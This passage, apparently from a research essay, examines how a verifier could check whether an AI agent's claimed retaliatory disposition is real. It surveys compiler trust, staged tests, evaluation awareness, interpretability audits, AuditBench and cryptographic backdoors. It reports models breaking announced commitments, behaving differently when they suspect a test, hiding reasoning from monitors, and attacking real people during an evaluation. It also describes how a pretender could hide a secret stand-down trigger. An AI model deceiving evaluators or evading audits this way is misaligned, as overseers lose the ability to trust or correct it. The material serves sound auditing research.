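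A claimant could use the same trick to make the compiler leave out the call to `strike`. The verifier would find no fault in the program's source or in the compiler's. Attestation would not expose the trick either if the verifier took its reference hash from a compiled file that the claimant supplied.

The simplest remedy is for the verifier to compile the inspected source with its own compiler and compare the result's hash with the one in the attestation. This works only if the same source always produces an identical file. Ordinary compilation often adds details such as the date, so programmers have developed *reproducible builds*, which remove these differences. Both sides also have to use the same version of the same compiler, which raises the question of whether that compiler can be trusted.

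David Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling*, from the 2000s, addresses this question with a second, unrelated compiler. The verifier uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source, then compiles the same source again with the resulting compiler. If the suspect compiler was faithfully built from that source, the final file should be identical to it, bit for bit. A mismatch shows a problem, though not necessarily tampering. To escape detection, the claimant would have to have planted a matching trick in the second compiler, which the verifier can choose in secret.

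Another approach is to prove that the compiler preserves the program's meaning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a verified C compiler, among the early successes of formal verification. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that researchers who tested CompCert found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Paraskevopoulou's proof covers one step of another verified compiler, for programs that finish. These proofs apply to the compiler's source code, so the verifier must still check that the compiler it runs was faithfully built from that source.

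The most direct solution is to prove the retaliation property for the machine code itself, so that no compiler has to be trusted. Chaudhuri and colleagues took this approach with Signal's unmodified code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the full run of a Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers. If a claimant supplies such a proof, Thompson's attack cannot go undetected, because the verifier can match the proved file directly to the attested one. The verifier still has to trust that the proof describes the processor accurately and that the real chip behaves as described.

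## Testing whether a learned policy retaliates

A learned policy has no readable rule for the verifier to inspect, but the verifier can run a copy of the claimant's model. The verifier connects the copy to simulated sensors and a dummy weapon, stages an attack, and records whether it orders a strike. The verifier would first need attestation or cryptographic proofs that the copy matches the claimant's model.

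The verifier has to record what the copy does, because asking it whether it would retaliate only produces another announcement. The verifier should also reset the copy before each trial, so that nothing carries over from earlier ones. The copy should have exactly the tools and memory that the claimant has, because with better tools it may carry out a strike in the test that the claimant could only announce. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies AI agents that promise things they cannot do.

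### Choosing the scenarios

An override clause might cancel retaliation only in a serious conflict, so the test attacks should range from a small theft to one that leaves the claimant with almost nothing.

The verifier should also vary how much the copy loses by retaliating, because this loss influences whether an agent with a changed preference retaliates but not whether an agent with a fixed rule does. The verifier can estimate the size of the revenge term by raising the loss step by step until the copy stops retaliating.

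A claimant may pass every test that leaves out compensation and still accept a small offer instead of retaliating, because it loses the offer if it strikes. Suppose striking back would leave the claimant 5 worse off, but it values revenge at 6, so it would strike without an offer. The verifier attacks, gains 10, and then offers the claimant 2 to let the matter rest. Striking would now leave the claimant 7 worse off than accepting, which outweighs the value of revenge. The claimant takes the offer and the verifier keeps 8.

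The tests also need to include orders to stand down. After a real attack, the claimant's owner may prefer −20 without retaliation to −25 with it, and try to call the retaliation off. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, but giving them a rule about who may release a promise corrected this. Without such a rule, an attacker might disarm a claimant by telling it to stop, so the orders in the tests should come from strangers and the verifier as well as the owner.

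### What language models threaten and what they do

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an action, and privately chose an action that could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option on a scale that went up to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. He counted an announcement as kept if the chosen action scored within 50 points of the announced one.

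| Model | Kept its announcement | Did more | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The last column matters most for deterrence, since an agent that does more than it threatened is no safer to attack. The models did at least roughly what they had announced in 74% to 90% of cases. These rates are all far above a threshold of 0.2, but Gemini's is below 0.8. They cover every announced move, however mild, so they are only weak evidence of whether the models would carry out threats to retaliate.

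Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Payne sorted the moves by the action taken, so a nuclear threat followed by a border skirmish counts as a low-level move. The percentages therefore don't show that Claude always carried out its gravest threats.

The models also issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, we will do Y". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. The 27% figure doesn't measure whether the models carried out their threats. It is also weak evidence that threats fail in general, because the game gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so even a target that believed a threat had a reason to keep escalating.

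GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model. In games with a fixed last turn it used them every time and won 75%. The deadline scenarios also described more serious dangers, such as the overthrow of the government, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. But a verifier that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have badly underestimated how readily it uses nuclear weapons.

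Gemini made a similar mistake in one of the games. GPT-5.2 had threatened nuclear action on turn 18 but used only conventional forces. On turn 19 Gemini cited its opponent's record of unfulfilled threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, and a simulated accident then escalated them to all-out war.

Models also differ in how readily they punish. Payne describes an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which proved catastrophic against hostile opponents. A verifier should therefore compare the claimant's model with an unmodified version, if it can get one. If the unmodified version strikes just as often, the strikes are not evidence that the claimant installed anything, although they are still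 a reason not to attack.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three frontier models play six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent made a private plan, then a public announcement, and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of departures from an announcement were already in the private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and depart from almost every announcement in another, so good conduct in one kind of conflict is poor evidence of how a model will behave in a different kind.

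An agent's reasoning may therefore reveal what it plans to do without containing any sign of deceit. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) sorted 8,815 broken promises by how far the agent acknowledged them. In 4,724 cases, more than half, the agent's reasoning did not refer to the promise. In a game about sharing a fishery, for example, GPT-5-nano announced a catch of one fish and took five.

None of these models claimed to have changed itself, so the experiments are mainly evidence about announced intentions. An installed disposition might be more reliable, but the verifier would have to stage attacks to find out.

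### How many trials are enough

Suppose the copy fails to retaliate in a share f of scenarios. The probability that it strikes in all of n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n.

If the copy never fails in n trials, the verifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%.

Deterrence rarely needs that much precision. A copy that struck only 20% of the time would have a 4% chance of striking in both of two trials, so two strikes in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 20%. For a threshold of 80%, 14 in a row are enough. The verifier needs many more trials because it has to cover many kinds of attack. If it divides 3,000 trials among 30 kinds and the copy strikes in all 100 trials of one kind, the upper limit on its failure rate for that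 kind is about 3%.

The trials must also be independent. Running one scenario 3,000 times shows how reliably the copy responds to that scenario, but gives little evidence about how it responds to other scenarios.

Rare exceptions are much harder to find. If an exception applies to one scenario in a million, 3,000 random trials have only about a 0.3% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about three million trials. If each trial took a minute, a thousand copies of the policy running in parallel could finish them in about two days. But an agent faking the disposition could respond by making the exception a thousand times rarer.

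The bound applies only to the mix of scenarios that the verifier sampled, so an exception that is rare in the tests can still cover every attack that matters. For example, the claimant might fail to retaliate whenever an attack destroys more than half of its hardware. Such attacks could make up a millionth of the test scenarios but all of the attacks that the verifier is seriously considering. If 10% of real attacks are of a kind missing from the tests, the overall failure rate could be just over 10%, even if the rate for the sampled mix is below 0.1%.

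Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, showed how hard a narrow behaviour can be to detect. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user's extreme views would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations, but in at most 1% of those about other politicians. They then audited the models with five black-box techniques, which involve querying a model without access to its weights. For each technique, they ran ten prompts three times each.

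The audits never revealed the behaviour when the prompts did not use knowledge of which politician was involved, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician, each technique still succeeded at most 17% of the time. By the formula, no detections in 30 trials rule out only rates above about 10%, and even that overstates the evidence because there were only ten different prompts.

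A verifier has one advantage over these auditors because it knows which attacks it is considering and can stage them. It only has to find the exceptions that would apply to its own plans.

### When the copy recognises a test

Even a faithful simulation of the planned attack fails as a test if the copy realises that it is a simulation. Current models often recognise that they may be being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

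A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, which Anthropic based on the model's internal states. Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Suspicion may also be most common in the scenarios where it would most interfere with a verifier's test. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that an earlier model considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, but more often in high-stakes scenarios such as resisting shutdown. A staged attack is likely to look just as suspicious.

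cheema objects that Anthropic reports hardly anything about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

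Safety researchers usually worry that a model will hide dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), for example, warns that a deceptive model may appear benign when it detects an evaluation and act differently once deployed. A claimant has the opposite incentive, which is to appear vengeful in the test, so as to deter the verifier, but hold back after a real attack.

A claimant built on an ordinary commercial model may have learned to look harmless whenever it suspects a test, and then been trained to look vengeful. These tendencies have opposite effects on test results, so a verifier can't assume that its tests overstate the chance of retaliation. It can check by running each attack with and without a line stating that this is a test, as in peralice's experiment. If the copy retaliates more often with the line, the verifier should suspect mimicry.

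Suppose a pretender strikes only when it believes it is being tested, and recognises each test with a probability of 96%, independently of the others. It will strike in all of 10 tests about two-thirds of the time, but in all of 100 tests less than 2% of the time. It would do better to strike unless it is sure that the attack is real. It would then pass nearly every test, but it would also retaliate against any real attack that it couldn't distinguish from a test. If it would retaliate against more than 20% of real attacks, a verifier with a threshold of 0.2 should not attack it, even though the disposition is fake.

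The verifier can't learn much from a high rate of suspicion in tests until it knows how often the model has the same suspicion in real situations. Models do sometimes mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The verifier therefore can't reliably predict what a copy will do from what it says about whether an attack is real.

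The verifier also cannot rely on the copy to write down its suspicions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports on AISI's tests of what models can work out without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

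Replaying records of real attacks would make tests harder for the model to recognise. But the model doesn't need to recognise tests if the claimant trains it to stand down on receiving a long secret code, which the claimant can send after a real attack. The verifier has almost no chance of guessing the code, so no realistic number of trials would expose the exception. The verifier could make hidden messages harder to send by insisting on a public wrapper that passes the model only sensor reports in a fixed format. Otherwise, the verifier needs evidence from inside the model.

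### When simulating an opponent pays

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another and learn exactly what that player will do. It assumes that the simulated player either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't react to being in one.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and Bobble takes $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she declines and neither gains anything.

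If Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is still an equilibrium in which she walks away, but there is also a new one in which Bobble defects only 7% of the time. A simulation that exposes a defector saves Alice $100,000, so at a 7% defection rate simulating saves her $7,000 on average, exactly what it costs. She simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. Defecting therefore earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. On average, the new equilibrium leaves Alice $16,250 better off and Bobble $25,000 better off than if Alice walks away.

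The main theorem extends this example to games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. In these games, except some with tied payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without it, provided that simulating subtracts little enough from the simulator's payoff. Kovařík and colleagues also found that a smaller deduction usually leads the other player to defect less, rather than leading the simulator to simulate more often. Similarly, a smaller deduction for checking reduced the share of fakes in the checking game.

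The theorem doesn't cover deterrence, because the claimant's commitment lowers the verifier's payoff from 10 to 0. Deterrence is closer to another of the paper's examples, the commitment game, in which the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 without simulation. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the other player commits itself and gets 2, while the simulator gets 1. The ability to simulate can therefore harm the simulator even when simulation is free and voluntary, so a verifier might want to refuse a copy of the claimant's model in advance.

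Simulation can also leave both sides worse off when one of them depends on a secret. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two business partners, one of whom protects the profits with a password. If the other partner can simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first won't go into business with them. A claimant that hands over a copy takes a similar risk, because the verifier can try thousands of attacks on the copy until one gets no response, then use that attack for real. Retaliating in 99.9% of scenarios offers little protection against an attacker that knows the other 0.1%. A genuine claimant might therefore limit the number of trials, or ask a neutral tester to run them and report only the totals.

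Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to distinguish simulation from reality as they become more capable. In Alice's case, if a defecting AI can fake cooperation in more than one simulation in six, defecting earns Bobble more than $25,000 on average even if Alice simulates every time. Bobble then always defects, so Alice walks away rather than trust the AI.

In the checking game, deterrence can survive much more faking, because the claimant gains only 2 by pretending and loses 20 if caught. If a share e of pretenders passes the check, the share of claims that are fake is 0.1/(1 − e) by Fearon's formula. A verifier with a threshold of 0.2 will hold back without checking as long as no more than 80% of claims are fake, and the share reaches 80% when e is 87.5%. If more than 87.5% of pretenders can recognise the test and fake a pass, the verifier does better not to test, and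 only the all-fake equilibrium remains.

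## Looking inside a learned policy

A verifier with *white-box access* to the claimant's model, meaning access to its weights, can do more than query a copy. It can record the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes at each layer, and change them to see how the output changes. If the model stands down when it receives a secret code, the verifier might find signs of this without guessing the code.

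### What the verifier is looking for

When a copy strikes back in a staged attack, the verifier can look inside it for a representation of the trigger, which would be a pattern of activations that appears when the input describes an attack but not when it describes something harmless. The verifier can then test whether that pattern causes the strike. If erasing the pattern stops the strike, and adding it to a peaceful scene produces one, the copy is probably striking because it has detected an attack.

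The verifier also has to show that no second path cancels the strike in other circumstances, which is much harder. The trigger's representation and the path to the strike are both active during a staged attack, so the verifier knows when to look, and one clear example is enough to prove they exist. A cancelling path may be inactive in every run the verifier can stage. To rule it out, the verifier has to account for everything in the network that could affect the strike, including parts that did nothing in any test.

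Suppose 1,000 components of the network can affect the decision to strike, and the verifier understands 990 of them. The verifier can probably trace the path from the trigger to the strike, but any of the other 10 components could still cancel the strike. Researchers understand real models less well than that. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they work may widen as models grow.

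An agent that has truly installed a retaliatory disposition also has paths in its network that cancel a strike, because a sensible agent doesn't strike in response to a false alarm. The verifier therefore has to work out when each path becomes active, not only whether one exists.

The main methods differ in what the verifier must have before it starts.

| Method | What the verifier needs beforehand | What the method can reveal |
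|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of what it is looking for | Whether the activations contain that information |
| Feature dictionary | A large sample of activations and a way to interpret the features | Concepts the model may be using, including unexpected ones |
| Intervention on activations | A pattern or component to change | Whether changing it alters behaviour |
| Limited fine-tuning | Examples of the suspected behaviour and something to compare with | Whether the model adopts that behaviour unusually easily |
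| Activation matching | A clean reference model and many ordinary prompts | Inputs on which the model does something unusual |

### Probes

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for the trigger, the verifier runs the copy on descriptions of attacks and of harmless events, then finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. The verifier can produce as many of these descriptions as it likes. A probe for the intention to stand down is harder to build, because the verifier doesn't know how to make the copy form that intention.

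In 2024, a result on *sleeper agents* seemed to offer a way around this problem. Researchers had trained these models to misbehave on a particular cue, and the hidden behaviour survived ordinary safety training. Haralambiev recounts in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) that MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes from generic yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probes almost always ranked a random case of misbehaviour above a random normal case, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%.

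Later work has shown that a probe can score well by picking up something that merely accompanies what it is meant to detect. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes for malicious instructions hidden in the text that an agent reads. Across six open models, simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the text within it, were enough to score 91% to 98% on the standard test. Probes trained in the usual way also flagged most harmless texts that closely resembled malicious ones. Testing on fresh data doesn't expose such a shortcut if the same correlation is present there.

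A verifier could make the same mistake if it staged every attack at the end of a long simulation. It should pair each attack with a harmless event that matches it in position, length and style.

Probes for deception can also miss a model that represents its own behaviour as right, because they rely on a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right or true.

Probes work well for monitoring a model while it acts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes for sabotage outperformed every monitor that read only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost, and that this advantage held up well as models became more capable. The probes also didn't depend on the model's written reasoning, which can be incomplete in recent models. But a probe can be no more accurate than the model's beliefs. If a model does damage only when a certain persona is active, probing it at other times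 may reveal nothing. Similarly, a claimant that would decide to stand down only after a real attack may have no such intention beforehand for a probe to detect.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The activations may distinguish attacks from harmless events even if the decision to strike depends on something else. To find out, the verifier has to trace how the activations affect the decision, or alter them and see whether the decision changes.

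### Feature dictionaries and single neurons

A network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The verifier doesn't have to choose the concepts in advance, so it might find a feature for "stand down" that it hadn't thought to test for.

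The verifier still has to interpret the features, usually by looking at which inputs activate each one. A feature that responds only to a secret code would stay inactive on every input without that code. The dictionary may not even contain such a feature, because the autoencoder learns from a sample of activations that probably includes none produced by the code. Barez and colleagues list other known problems, including features that never activate and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Not finding a "stand down" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such exception.

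A language model's own neurons may be more useful than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely, with as few units active at a time, using the neurons in the layers between its attention steps as using autoencoder features. This let them trace circuits, the connected components that produce a particular output, directly through the neurons.

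Tracing would help a verifier follow the path from an attack to a strike without relying on an autoencoder that may have left something out. It helps less with a dormant exception, because it explains how the model arrived at an output it produced, and the verifier may never see the output that the exception would produce.

### Changing the activations

The study closest to retaliation used *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, first built a pattern for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They had the model respond to 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions, and subtracted the average activations for the selfish answers from those for the altruistic ones. They then added this *persona vector* at one layer as the model played economic games:

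new activation = old activation + β × persona vector,

where β sets the strength. Without steering, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100. With β at 3, it gave up to $55.

Sun and Zhang also made a vector for forgiveness and tested it in games that included a past betrayal and costly punishment. As they increased β, another language model rated the answers as more forgiving in every game, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games. In the trust game, for instance, it talked about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30. A verifier that looked for a "retaliation" vector would therefore have to measure whether the copy orders a strike, since the vector might change only how vengeful the copy sounds.

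Subtracting a vector had weaker and less predictable effects than adding it. If a verifier subtracts the vector it thinks represents retaliation and the copy still strikes, that vector may still be involved in retaliation. Sun and Zhang also found that the model represented its own altruism partly separately from the altruism it expected of others. A verifier could mistake the claimant's expectation that other agents will retaliate for the claimant's own disposition to retaliate.

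A vector may also be less specific than its label suggests. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five supposedly separate traits and found that all five changed the same tendency, how independently the model acted. If a "retaliation" vector makes a copy strike, the verifier should check whether it also makes the copy more likely to take unrelated actions without asking.

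### Fine-tuning that brings out hidden behaviour

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only about 3% to 25% of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. The limit matters because neither model learns anything if too few parameters can change, and both learn the behaviour if all of them can.

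Kane and colleagues first made five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as leaving out obvious risks or arguing against its own shutdown, which appeared only when the model's instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard prompting attacks brought out the fault about as often in the faulty models as in the clean ones. When they trained 5% of each model's parameters on examples of the fault, without the cue, the faulty model learned it faster than the clean one in all five pairs.

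The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters on examples of this made the model show the behaviour 64% as strongly as training all the parameters did. For angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which a large search had never found in this model, the figure was 0%.

Training a copy of the model to bring out hidden behaviour suits a verifier unusually well, because the verifier knows what that behaviour would be. It can train the copy on examples of absorbing an attack without needing the stand-down code. The results are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. A genuine claimant probably began as an ordinary model that didn't retaliate, and some of that restraint may remain in its weights, so it might relearn restraint quickly too. To judge what speed is suspicious,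 the verifier would need a model with a real disposition installed in the same way.

Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there. The method also doesn't reveal the cue, so a verifier who got a positive result still wouldn't know which attacks are safe.

### Searching without knowing the behaviour

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method for an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The auditor trains a public model, believed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so this reference model learns the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the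 distance between their activations across layers. A large total suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour all came first. Eight models with planted triggers scored from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. The lowest-scoring model was a sleeper agent, but even in that model, prompts with the trigger were about 11 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses were about 4 above. Near misses matter because an auditor is more likely to come across one than the exact trigger.

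Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade the method by training a suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, but they could not hide the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour.

An agent with the retaliatory disposition it claims would already differ from the clean model. Prompts about attacks should therefore stand out for a genuine claimant as well as for a pretender, so the verifier has to look for further differences that the claim doesn't explain. A random stand-down code may also have no near misses. The two models out of eight that had arbitrary strings as triggers got the highest scores, 0.88 and 0.91, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. A verifier might not know which ones to include.

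### What AuditBench found

People can have a tool that reveals evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations or criticising AI regulation.

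None of the 14 behaviours is retaliatory, and the other studies did not test an installed retaliatory disposition either. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector comes closest, and Kane and colleagues used angry outbursts only for comparison. The success rates below therefore indicate which tools and conditions make hidden behaviour easier to find, but not how often a verifier would catch an agent that falsely claims it would retaliate.

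Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four models. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing a model with the behaviour. The researchers then trained all four models not to confess. One model in each pair learned only from answers with the confessions removed, while the other learned through a stricter method, KTO, that also penalised the original confessions.

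An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model. It could always write instructions for the model and converse with it, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Overall success rate |
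|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Each used a helper model to write varied prompts and collect the answers, which the investigator seldom did well on its own. When the investigator had the raw-text tool without a helper, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs.

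White-box tools helped only with the easiest models. The table compares the average of the five white-box tools with conversation alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Standard | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Standard | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

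Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the standard method, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained with conversations and KTO. On the second group, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 points over just talking to the model. This is a bad sign for verifiers, because a pretender has no reason to choose the training method that is easiest to detect.

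Extra information could make the investigator do worse by sending it after false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. In other cases the investigator had the right clue but missed its meaning. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

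White-box tools were sometimes very useful. One model trained on documents was hostile to AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this through conversation in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders and in 14 with *activation oracles*, which are models trained to describe activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper.

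The investigator's poor use of its tools may partly reflect the limitations of Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as agents improve. A verifier also has an easier question than this investigator had, because it already suspects that the hidden behaviour is a failure to retaliate. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours added by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

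We can apply these success rates to the earlier example, where one claimant in ten is genuine and the verifier's threshold is 0.2. If an audit exposes 58% of pretenders, 42% pass. If 95% of genuine claimants also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a claimant is genuine by about 2.26, just above the 2.25 needed for deterrence. If the audit exposes only 22.2% of pretenders, a pass multiplies the odds by about 1.2, and the verifier attacks. The 95% is an assumption, because every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

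### What cryptography rules out

Better tools will not necessarily find everything. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a behaviour in some classes of model so that no efficient method can detect it, even from the full weights. This result is more relevant than Rice's theorem to a verifier facing a pretender, because it concerns models deliberately built to resist inspection, whereas Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program.

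The proofs don't cover the large models that run today's AI agents. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs that allow for full access to the weights apply to simple models with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers, but only if they meet several restrictions, including a first layer that is random and stays fixed during training. Other researchers have proved a version for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical because it relies on very inefficient cryptography and requires even models without a backdoor to have an unnatural design.

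So nobody has shown that a pretender could hide an exception in a current large model with this kind of guarantee. But the theorems do mean a verifier can't assume that full access to the weights will always be enough.

The defender has a better chance if it only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and alters the function to give a different answer on the trigger but behave the same almost everywhere else. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

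A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if the altered function differs from the original on a small enough share of inputs. How small depends on how complex the functions can be. The defender learns from other inputs what the function normally does, predicts its answer for the input in question, and compares that prediction with the actual answer. A defender with realistic computing power can still win if the functions are of a kind that can be learned efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that such a defender cannot reliably win against all circuits of practical size.

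A genuine claimant might make its promise more believable by putting such a detector in the public wrapper around its model, to block suspicious inputs before they can cancel a strike. But the theory's guarantees depend on the trigger being random. A claimant chooses its own code, and Christiano and colleagues point out that hiding a backdoor becomes too easy when the attacker can choose the trigger.

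They are more hopeful about *mechanistic* defences, which examine how a model arrives at its answer. Their example is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A hidden exception for one rare input needs an unusually long series, so the defender only has to count the questions. They have few other examples, and one obvious extension fails. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a single hidden exception even though every part of it behaves normally on ordinary inputs. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the exception, but nobody knows how to do the same for a large neural network.

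Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic worst case by accident, though it could well produce a model that is hard to read in a looser sense. This is reassuring about honest developers, but a pretender may be trying to produce an unreadable model. They also suggest, more usefully for a verifier, that access to the whole training process, including the data, may reveal a trigger that the finished weights conceal. A genuine claimant could hand over its training records along with cryptographic proofs that it carried out each step as recorded. Goldwasser and colleagues add that someone would have to make sure the random numbers used in training were chosen honestly, for example by letting the verifier supply them.

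### Whether advanced AIs will be able to read each other

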